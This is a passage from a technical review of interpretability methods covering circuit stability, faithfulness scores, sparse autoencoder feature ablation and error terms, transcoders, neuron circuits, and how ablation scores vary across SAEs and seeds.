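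The bootstrap can also help choose the edges. For example, a search could drop any edge whose average effect changes sign between resamples. Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrapping in 2025 to select more faithful edges, as Méloux and colleagues note.

### Do paraphrased prompts use the same circuit?

A bootstrap only reuses the prompts in the dataset, so it can't show how different wording would change the results. The two studies of variance seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, the highest of their three comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that different templates activate different circuits, and concluded that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible.

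Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, then compared the circuits across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost no overlap between the groups. Noise from searching on single prompts would not alone explain this, because it would have made circuits differ just as much within a group.

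One test applied the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". On this second prompt, the full model gave the right form of the verb 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 7 points more. The first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 22 points more than the right one.

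The two results are compatible because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Suppose half of the prompts use one set of 10 edges and the other half use 10 other edges. Every dataset with this mix gives the same circuit of 20 edges, so the overlap between datasets is 1, while the overlap between the two kinds of prompt is 0. For any given prompt, 10 of the circuit's edges are unnecessary. Paraphrasing the prompts would change the averaged circuit only if it changed the mix.

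Méloux and colleagues also left SVA, the task where Wu and colleagues describe the clearest split, out of their paraphrasing test because its prompts are so simple. On Greater-Than, the average circuits weren't especially stable in every model either, with an overlap of 0.64 under paraphrasing in Llama-3.2-1B. So the figure of 0.799 is evidence that an average circuit can stay similar when prompts are reworded, but it is little evidence about whether individual prompts use that circuit.

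Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic than their evidence supports. They argue that nobody can test every template because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But if the many SVA templates use only two circuits, a researcher may need to find only those two. Still, nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which templates share a circuit, and larger models may behave differently.

Weight-sparse models don't seem to give more consistent results across prompt templates. Wu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on prompts that require closing a string with the right quotation mark. The average overlap between the parts found for different templates was 0.31–0.34 in sparse models, compared with 0.37–0.38 in ordinary ones. Sparse models with more zero weights had more overlap between templates, but also between different tasks, so they may just have been reusing the same few parts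 for everything.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness scores can also be extreme on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on some prompts, even though the IOI circuit looked reasonable on average. Readers might take such a score as a sign that the circuit lacks something the prompt needs.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by searching for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit more than one. The extreme scores remained. On one SVA template in GPT-2 small, circuits of about 826 edges had a low error on most prompts, but one had an error of about 20, which means that circuit's score was 2,000 percentage points away from perfect.

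They trace most of these cases to the denominator. Their faithfulness score is the change in the circuit's output between the matched prompt and the normal one, divided by the same change in the full model. When the full model's output hardly changes, a small discrepancy becomes an enormous percentage:

| | Full model | Circuit | Difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 95% |
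| Weak preference | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 600% |

These numbers are invented, but the real prompts showed the same pattern. The percentages tended to be worst on prompts where the full model's output changed least, even though the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

Wu and colleagues also explain why the difference doesn't shrink in proportion. On prompts where the model's response is weaker, its most important edges contribute much less, while the many minor edges contribute almost as much as before. A circuit of fixed size leaves out the minor edges, so it misses a larger share of the total contribution on these prompts. They checked this on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and found the expected correlations for most templates, though many were not statistically significant.

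A poor circuit can also look good on a single prompt. For the prompt with the worst score, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27, but larger circuits had errors of up to about 80. The small circuit presumably matched the model by chance. For single prompts, Wu and colleagues therefore report the worst error among all circuits of at least the chosen size.

Their explanation seems convincing for the most extreme scores, and it is another reason to average the outputs over all prompts before dividing. But weak preferences still matter. A model that barely prefers one answer is close to making a mistake, and the circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on IOI reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its errors. A circuit that gives 0.12 instead of 0.02 prefers its answer six times as strongly as the model does, which matters to anyone studying why the model's preference is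 so weak. Reporting the plain difference next to the percentage would show this without letting a few tiny denominators dominate.

### What to report, and what it costs

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every paper on a circuit report the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and how much the rate at which those circuits disagree with the model varies. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, though they stress that this threshold is tentative. It is also demanding, since only one of their own eight combinations of task and model reached it, and that circuit had a single edge.

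The overlap between circuits depends on their sizes, so it needs careful interpretation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, EAP-IG found 28 edges with mean values and 16 with counterfactual ones, and their overlap was 0.571. Since 16/28 = 0.571, the larger circuit must contain every edge of the smaller one, so the two searches agreed completely on the most important edges. A third search used counterfactual values and took the median of the scores. It found 10 edges and shared only three with the largest circuit, an overlap of 0.086. These two circuits really do differ, although all three matched the model's answers about equally often.

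A list of how often each edge appears is more informative than a single average. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. A researcher could reasonably make claims about such frequent edges and treat the rare ones as uncertain.

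For gradient-based methods, the bootstrap takes less computation than it might seem. With counterfactual values, a prompt's edge scores don't depend on the other prompts in the dataset, so one can calculate them once, save them and average them again for each resample. For 1,000 prompts and 32,491 edges, this means storing about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. Testing the 100 circuits takes more computation, since testing each on 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 ablated runs in total.

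Methods that train a circuit have no such shortcut. A UGS search on GPT-2 small takes one to two hours on an A100 GPU, so 100 resamples would take 100 to 200 hours. A researcher with less compute could use four separate samples, as Wu and colleagues did, which gives a rougher estimate of the overlap.

Researchers can't detect spoofing or a biased gradient with any of these resamples, because every resample repeats the same error. To check for a biased gradient, they need to ablate at least the top-ranked edges exactly. To check whether the results depend on wording, they can run the search on each template separately before averaging across templates.

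## How can an SAE feature be ablated without adding the SAE's own error?

Ablating an SAE feature can add another systematic error that more prompts won't remove. An SAE rebuilds an activation only approximately, so passing the rebuilt version to the later layers changes more than the chosen feature. The usual solution is to keep the original activation and subtract only that feature's contribution.

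Marks and colleagues write the activation as an exact sum:

x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and the error term ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the SAEs they trained for Pythia-70M, the error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. A single feature usually accounts for a small share too, so the error can be large by comparison. For example, if the error term accounts for 10% of the variance and 100 equally strong, perpendicular features share the other 90%, each feature accounts for 0.9%. The error term is then √(10/0.9), or about 3.3, times as long as any one feature's contribution.

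### Two ways to remove a feature

There are two ways to set feature i to zero:

- **Reconstruction:** leave the feature out of the sum and pass on x̂ − fᵢvᵢ. This deletes the error term as well.
- **Subtraction:** pass on x − fᵢvᵢ. This keeps the error term and all the other features.

Code for the subtraction method often computes two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it, and adds their difference to the original activation. The result is the same, because the constant b and the other features appear in both reconstructions and cancel:

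x + (x̂ − fᵢvᵢ) − x̂ = x − fᵢvᵢ

Suppose the feature's contribution has length 2, and the error term has length 4 and is perpendicular to it.

| What the later layers receive | Change from the original activation | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ − fᵢvᵢ | −fᵢvᵢ − ε | √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 |
| x − fᵢvᵢ | −fᵢvᵢ | 2 |
| x + (x̂ − fᵢvᵢ) − x̂ | −fᵢvᵢ | 2 |

With the reconstruction method, the error term makes up 16/20, or 80%, of the squared length of the change. Ablating a different feature of length 2 would move the activation just as far and in much the same direction (cosine similarity 0.8). So if deleting the error term harms the output, every feature will look important.

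Comparing the edited reconstruction with the full one would not fully correct for this. The two differ only by the feature, but both runs lack the error term, which can change how later layers respond. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, p + q − 5), where the feature supplies p = 2 and the error term supplies q = 4. The neuron normally outputs 1, and subtracting the feature lowers this to 0. Without the error term, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the feature, so the comparison would wrongly show no effect.

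In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) keep the SAE's error term in every intervention. For zero ablation, they subtract the feature's contribution, fᵢvᵢ, at each token position. For mean ablation, they add (r − fᵢ)vᵢ, where r is a fixed reference strength, which sets the feature to r instead of zero. Resampling and counterfactual ablation work the same way, with r taken from another input.

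The length of a change doesn't determine its effect, though. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked the features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the change was only a quarter as long. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

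Subtraction also removes only as much of a feature as the SAE detects. If the model represents a concept with strength 10 and the SAE estimates 8, the remaining 2 is in the error term and stays in the activation. The ablation then understates the concept's importance. This seems better than deleting everything the SAE missed, but a small effect may occur because the SAE underestimated the feature's strength.

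### A test in GPT-2 small

Udell (2024), in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, used the difference between two reconstructions to look for chains of features that pass information between layers. He placed an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and gave the model the text "Copyright (C", after which it predicted a closing parenthesis with 82.3% probability. He then zeroed the features one at a time, measured how the features in the next layer changed, and kept the largest effects.

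This produced four chains. One seemed to track whether text was inside parentheses, two dealt with words beginning with C, and one dealt with acronyms. To test these interpretations, Udell ablated each whole chain on a new prompt. As a control, he ablated feature number 0 in each of the same layers. The table gives the change in the probability of the model's top answer, in percentage points.

| Chain | New prompt | Top answer | Chain ablated | Control ablated |
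|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | The same | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The parenthesis and acronym chains had far larger effects than their controls. Ablating the parenthesis chain removed nearly all the probability of a closing parenthesis, including versions followed by a full stop or comma, and raised the probability of an opening parenthesis by 32.6 points. For both C-word chains, the control lowered the top answer about as much as the chain did, so that drop is not evidence that the chains had a special role.

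The other tokens do suggest a difference for the first C-word chain. Ablating it raised the probability of a full stop by 29.2 points and of a comma by 6.1, as if "C" were already a complete word. After the control ablation, the model still favoured continuations of "C", such as "Q", "red" and "AG". For the second chain, both ablations only replaced some continuations with others, so there is no similar evidence of a difference.

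The controls were also weak. Udell matched them by layer and number of features but not by strength, and used only one control for each chain. Subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing, so at least one control feature must have been active in the C-word prompt. A fairer test would use many random chains of active features whose contributions are about as long as those in the chain under study.

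David Udell had hoped that ablating the chains on random web text would have no effect where the features' meanings didn't apply, but the output changed in apparently random ways. A commenter suggested that features interfere with one another because their directions aren't exactly perpendicular. But this early check averaged over only a few hundred short passages. Udell noted in a later post that the results "do clean up at scale", so the early noise may have been largely due to the small sample.

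Udell also tried the reverse test, ablating every feature except those in a chain, and this destroyed the model's output. His formula keeps the SAE's error term even here, so a missing error term can't have been the cause. More likely, the remaining features formed a very abnormal activation that also lacked most of the information the model needs to continue a text.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. A real activation usually sits on a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output. The researchers built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some statistical and geometric properties of real ones, but these activations lacked the plateaus. A plausible set of features therefore isn't enough to make an activation behave like a real one.

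Udell concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, that a chain works as a circuit by itself, must be false. That seems right, but this version was very demanding, since a few features about parentheses could hardly supply the grammar and context needed for a sensible prediction. Replacing the other features with their averages over similar prompts would have been a less demanding test.

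### Error terms as parts of a circuit

Marks and colleagues keep the error terms and treat them as components. In their sparse feature circuits, each node is one feature or one error term at a particular token position. They estimate each node's effect with a more accurate form of attribution patching and include the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, so an error term can enter the circuit even though nobody knows what it represents.

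They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. But this comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector that may carry many kinds of information.

They therefore also measured faithfulness without error terms. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. This difference makes sense because an SAE on an MLP's output reconstructs only what one layer adds, while an SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything the model has computed so far.

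In the reverse test, ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term in place. The features were therefore necessary for agreement, but they couldn't produce it without the error terms.

Ablating features can also be useful in practice while the error terms stay in the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. If the error terms had carried much usable information about gender, agreement with gender should have stayed higher.

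When SAEs are installed in several layers, researchers must also decide how to handle the error terms in layers after the ablated one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes each error term on the normal input and holds it fixed. The model with SAEs then gives exactly the same output as the original before any ablation, and an ablation can change later SAE outputs only through their features.

Keeping the SAE's error term fixed can hide part of an effect. Suppose an ablation in layer 3 should reduce some quantity in layer 5 by 10, and the features of the layer 5 SAE capture 8 of that reduction. With a fixed error term, the quantity falls by only 8. If the researcher recalculates the error term from the altered activation, the quantity falls by the full 10. Fixed error terms are suited to measuring how much of an effect passes through the features, while recalculated ones are better for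 measuring the total effect.

### What do the error terms do?

Early evidence suggested that later layers were unusually sensitive to the error term, so deleting it could distort the model's output. In 2024, Gurnee either replaced an activation in GPT-2 small's residual stream with its SAE reconstruction or moved it equally far in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random move, depending on the layer, and Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological".

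Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this comparison was unfair. A random direction spreads the change evenly over all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose nearly all the variation lies in 100 dimensions, and the model responds mainly to those. Within them, a random change of length 4 has a length of only about 4 × √(100/768) = 1.4. An SAE error of the same total length that lies mostly in those 100 dimensions would have a length of nearly 4 there, so it would naturally have a larger effect.

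Daniel Lee's forum write-up (2024) compares SAE reconstructions with a new random baseline on about 2 million tokens. The baseline draws two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and uses the difference between them as the direction of change. The reconstructions changed the output much more than random changes spread evenly across all directions. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the new baseline, while at other layers their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller.

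So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. But this doesn't justify deleting them, because an equally large change in an ordinary direction also disturbs the output. In the earlier example, the error term was twice as long as the feature's contribution, so deleting it could easily do more damage than ablating the feature.

The errors also follow a pattern. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. The damage from deleting error terms is therefore unlikely to average out over prompts, and a larger SAE may not help much on the prompts where the errors are worst. Engels et al. also suggest that the part no linear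 function can predict may be a different kind of error, introduced by the SAE itself.

A 2025 forum study examined what error terms contribute to subject-verb agreement across a clause in Gemma-2-2B. For example, "The girls that the assistants hate" needs a plural verb such as "go". Weak preferences can produce extreme faithfulness scores, so the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526.

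They then replaced the residual-stream error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, meaning the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb. Replacing the error terms in small groups of neighbouring layers had much less effect, especially early in the model, but replacing them in layers 11–18 alone lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

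The researchers suspected that the error terms held unfinished versions of features that an SAE could detect only some layers later. To test this, they kept the error terms ablated but restored the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values. Faithfulness recovered to 0.75–0.85.

This is only weak evidence for their idea. Restoring late features directly supplies information about the right verb, so it could repair the output regardless of what the error terms contained. The error terms might equally hold complete features that are missing from the dictionaries, an alternative the researchers list. The ablation itself is more informative because it shows that, on this task, a model running only on reconstructions would lose most of the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain.

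### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes it easier to follow a feature that would otherwise reappear in many separate dictionaries. To ablate such a feature fully, a researcher has to subtract its contribution at every layer it writes to.

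Transcoders also have reconstruction errors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top answer matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The original model got these prompts right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text. Errors can also compound across layers, because earlier errors alter the input to later features.

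To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing error back at each layer and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their normal values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly. The error terms appear in the resulting graph as nodes with no incoming connections, so the graph can show what an error term affects but not what produced it. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another.

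Ameisen and colleagues point out that an exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. They tested this by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features responded as the graph predicted. The later features generally changed in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

The main drawback is the training required. Their transcoders had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They think the clearer circuits justify the training, but say that simpler transcoders, or even ordinary neurons, can still give useful results.

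David Udell argues in a later post that cross-layer methods are necessary. He and his collaborators applied the circuit-finding method of Marks and colleagues to five prompts in GPT-2 small. The most important final feature matched the model's top answer on only two of them, and even on those, the features feeding into it mostly had no clear meaning. The method can therefore fail to produce a readable explanation. But the project used only five prompts in one small model and didn't test a transcoder on the same prompts, so we can't conclude that the lack of cross-layer features was the reason.

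### SAEs trained for use at several layers

SAEs can also be trained to work better together. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately on different layers learn much of the same information. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map plus a constant to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on what this prediction misses. It reconstructs the whole activation by adding the SAE's output to the prediction.

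They measured the damage in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. They replaced the activations at four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B in a single run, so that errors could build up. The new SAEs raised cross-entropy by 0.743–1.093, compared with 1.591–2.371 for ordinary SAEs.

This is a large improvement, but a rise of 0.743 still divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.1 (e^0.743), and a rise of 1.093 divides it by about 3. So even with these SAEs, an ablation that feeds the reconstructions to the rest of the model would start from a badly damaged model.

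The gain also depends on how many features may be active per token. In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better in the same kind of run when very few features were active, and the new SAEs did better with 160 or 320. The new SAEs recovered less of the activations' variance at every setting (78–86%, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs), even where they preserved the model's predictions better. So the variance an SAE recovers is a poor guide to how much its reconstruction will disturb the output.

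Better reconstructions don't guarantee better ablations either. In one test on Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues ablated features linked to an unwanted attribute and measured whether this removed the attribute without damaging the useful information. Ordinary SAEs scored higher than the new SAEs in all eight comparisons. In the one with 160 active features and ablations in every selected layer, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and the new SAEs −0.124. The new SAEs usually did better in another test, which aimed to affect one concept without affecting the others.

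This method requires training new SAEs instead of downloading existing ones. Poduval and colleagues trained each on 500 million tokens. The maps between layers also take up memory, which could become a problem with wider models or many layers.

### Resampling the other features

None of these SAE designs solves the problem Udell met when he kept only a few features and set the rest to zero. In a forum project on a tiny language model trained on Shakespeare, researchers tried to fill in the missing features with plausible values instead. Their method, cluster resampling, works as follows:

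1. Choose the features to keep and note their strengths on the current token.
2. Search the training data for tokens where those features have similar strengths.
3. Take the values of all the other features from one of these tokens.
4. Run the rest of the model, repeat with several of the tokens, and average the results.

If a kept feature means "this word contains an l", for example, the replacement values come from other words containing an l, so they are more likely to fit with the kept feature than zeros or values from a random word. The researchers also reset the activation to its normal value before testing the next layer, so the SAE errors didn't build up.

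In one example, cluster resampling needed 20 features to keep the average KL divergence at 0.20 per layer, while zero ablation needed 59 features for 0.18. Ordinary resampling couldn't reach the target of 0.25. The researchers think this is because it switches on too many features that should be inactive.

But the circuit is smaller partly because the test is easier. Suppose feature B is always active when feature A is. Keeping A lets the method restore B from similar tokens, so B seems unnecessary even if the later layers use only B. The method finds features that are enough to infer the rest, which may not be the features the later layers use.

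It is also slow, because each search compares the current token with stored values for the whole training set. The model had only 216,000 parameters, and a large model would need a faster search or an approximation.

### Neurons

Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by ablating neurons, whose values are already part of the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller by using neurons' values before the MLP's final matrix mixes them, rather than the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons often used. They therefore dispute the usual objection that a circuit needs too many neurons, though neurons are also criticized as hard to interpret.

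They also estimated each neuron's importance with a different method, RelP, which treats quantities such as the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as fixed when it computes gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients they tested. They still evaluated the circuits by mean ablation in the unmodified model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's performance on the task. These circuits were about as small as the SAE feature circuits, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes. The large advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features may therefore have come partly from which neurons they compared them with. However, the two studies used different models. The newer one also tested only MLP neurons here and left the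 attention layers working normally, so the 200 neurons don't fully explain how the model chooses the verb.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and selected by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six, in ways that fitted their labels.

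Neurons seem the simplest choice when the main goal is a reliable ablation, since they need no extra training and leave no error term. If no small group of neurons clearly represents the concept being studied, subtracting an SAE feature from the original activation is better.

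## When can two feature ablation scores be compared?

Subtracting a feature from the original activation avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, but the researcher still has to choose where to measure the feature's effect. A feature is active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure at the one or few where it is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that these tokens depend on the SAE under test, because the SAE computes the feature's strength. A researcher who compares two SAEs may therefore measure the same feature at different tokens.

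In a hypothetical example, two SAEs contain the same two features, and ablating a feature at any given token has the same effect in both SAEs.

| Feature | Strongest token in SAE A | Effect there | Strongest token in SAE B | Effect there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "bank" | 0.8 | "river" | 0.2 |
| 2 | "loan" | 0.3 | "debt" | 0.7 |

Feature 1 looks more important in SAE A and feature 2 in SAE B, although the only difference is where the researcher measured them.

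### Own tokens and shared tokens

Noël trained six SAEs for each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model's six SAEs started from the same random weights, so feature 50, for example, began as the same direction in all six. One SAE was the baseline. Of the other five, one used a lower learning rate, one used half as many active features per token, one was trained on text in a different order, and two kept their decoder directions close to the starting values, one with a tighter limit than the other.

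Noël ablated each feature at up to six tokens and measured the KL divergence between the normal and ablated predictions. With 384 test sequences, any two SAEs agreed on a feature's strongest token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5% agreement.

To see how much this matters, Noël measured the same features again at tokens where they were active in all six SAEs. The table gives the share of the variance that comes from differences between SAEs on particular features. This share excludes differences that affect a feature in every SAE or every feature in one SAE.

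| Model | Features | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means the disagreement was too small to detect, so most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs was a difference between tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël concluded from the first kind of measurement that a feature's causal importance isn't a property of the feature. Noël withdrew that claim after running the second kind.

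The choice of token also affects scores within a single SAE. In a smaller run on Gemma-2-2B, differences between measurements of the same feature in the same SAE made up 67.4% of the variance. The token's position in the text and the feature's activation strength there explained almost none of this, so there is no simple correction for a badly chosen token. Noël suggests that an average or a distribution over tokens may be a better score than a single measurement.

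### Why more text makes the disagreement worse

A larger corpus can make the choice of a feature's strongest token less stable, even though more data usually makes an average more stable. Suppose a feature's two highest strengths in a small corpus are 10 and 8. The same token will still be strongest in a second SAE whose strengths differ by up to 5%. If a larger corpus adds tokens with strengths of 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9, differences of 5% can change which token is strongest.

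Noël's results fit this explanation. As the corpus grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, agreement on the strongest token fell from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B.

These SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, but poor training may not fully explain their disagreement, because Noël also found disagreement among six SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. After Noël matched their features by direction, agreement on the strongest token ranged from 30% to 48% across the 15 pairs of SAEs. In the two pairs that Noël examined more closely, agreement reached only 60% and 52% even for features with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

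### What shared tokens leave out

Only 55% of the tested features in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B were active in all six SAEs at a common token. The remaining features tended to be those whose strongest tokens varied most, so measuring at a common token tends to cover the easier cases.

Noël's first rule for choosing shared tokens also favoured agreement, because it ranked tokens by the feature's lowest strength in any of the six SAEs. Noël then tried a second rule, which took candidates from each SAE's own strongest tokens and kept those where all six were active. Disagreement stayed at 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so part of the smaller model's improvement came from the choice of tokens.

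Comparing two SAEs only at tokens where the feature is active in both can also hide a real difference between them. If one SAE detects the feature at a token and the other misses it, ablating the feature there does nothing in the second SAE. Someone choosing between the two would want to know this, but the comparison excludes that token. It would help to report the score on shared tokens together with how often the feature is active in both SAEs at the same token.

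### Special tokens and the size of the intervention

Noël names two other choices that can reverse a comparison. One is whether to include special tokens, such as Gemma's start-of-text marker. The activation at this marker is unusually large, and the SAE reconstructs it poorly. Including the marker lowered the explained variance of one Gemma Scope SAE from 0.863 to −3.5, so the squared error was 4.5 times the error from always guessing the average activation.

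This evidence concerns reconstruction, but including the marker in the average could change an ablation score too. Suppose ablating feature P has an effect of 5 at the marker and 0.10 at each of 99 other tokens, while ablating feature Q has an effect of 0.12 at every token. Q has the larger average effect without the marker (0.12 against 0.10), but P has the larger average with it (0.149 against 0.12). Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the first token unchanged in every ablation.

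The other choice is whether to divide the effect by the length of the vector that the ablation removes.

| Feature | Length removed | Effect (KL divergence) | Effect per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Q | 3 | 0.03 | 0.010 |

In these invented numbers, P has twice Q's effect before the division and half Q's effect afterwards. Noël found a similar reversal when comparing the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's features with features of similar frequency in an untrained SAE. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones before the division and 1.69 times afterwards, and both 95% intervals excluded 1.

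Noël recommends the divided score. I would report both, because the raw effect measures what the model loses when a feature is removed at its usual strength, while the divided score is closer to measuring how sensitive the model is to that direction. Dividing by the length of the change corrects for size only partly. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that length, so a feature that is twice as strong would still get about twice the divided score.

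### SAEs trained from different seeds

Noël's six SAEs shared a seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. In practice, SAEs often have different seeds, and their features may not correspond at all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too. In an SAE with 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared. In a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M, 42% were.

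They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, but Noël writes that every public collection varies the seed. If DeepMind is right, SAEs with different seeds might agree on the strongest token even less often than the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

A later study of 96 SAEs for GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. This doesn't contradict the lower figure of 30%, because the study used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing the unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's next-token loss only slightly. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers also removed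 four times as many of them as stable ones, and the loss still changed only slightly.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE. For example, one SAE might represent the activation (3, 3, 3) with three features, one along each axis, and another might use a single diagonal feature. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, so none of the features match. Ablating the diagonal feature removes the whole activation, while ablating one axis feature removes a third of the activation's squared length. Ablating all three axis features would also remove the whole activation, making the two experiments comparable.

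### Does the same ablation work in another SAE?

Features that point in the same direction may still be active at different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore directly compared the effects of ablating matched features. (A different Li proposed optimal ablation with Janson.) The study used the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, so its figures may not apply to language models.

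Li ablated a feature wherever it was active in the image, then separately ablated its match from an SAE with another seed. If the two ablations change the encoder's output by δ and δ′, the error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For instance, a match whose effect has the right direction but half the size would just pass.

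The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% and 70% in the three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE with random decoder directions. In the combination with the lowest share, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of them failed, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

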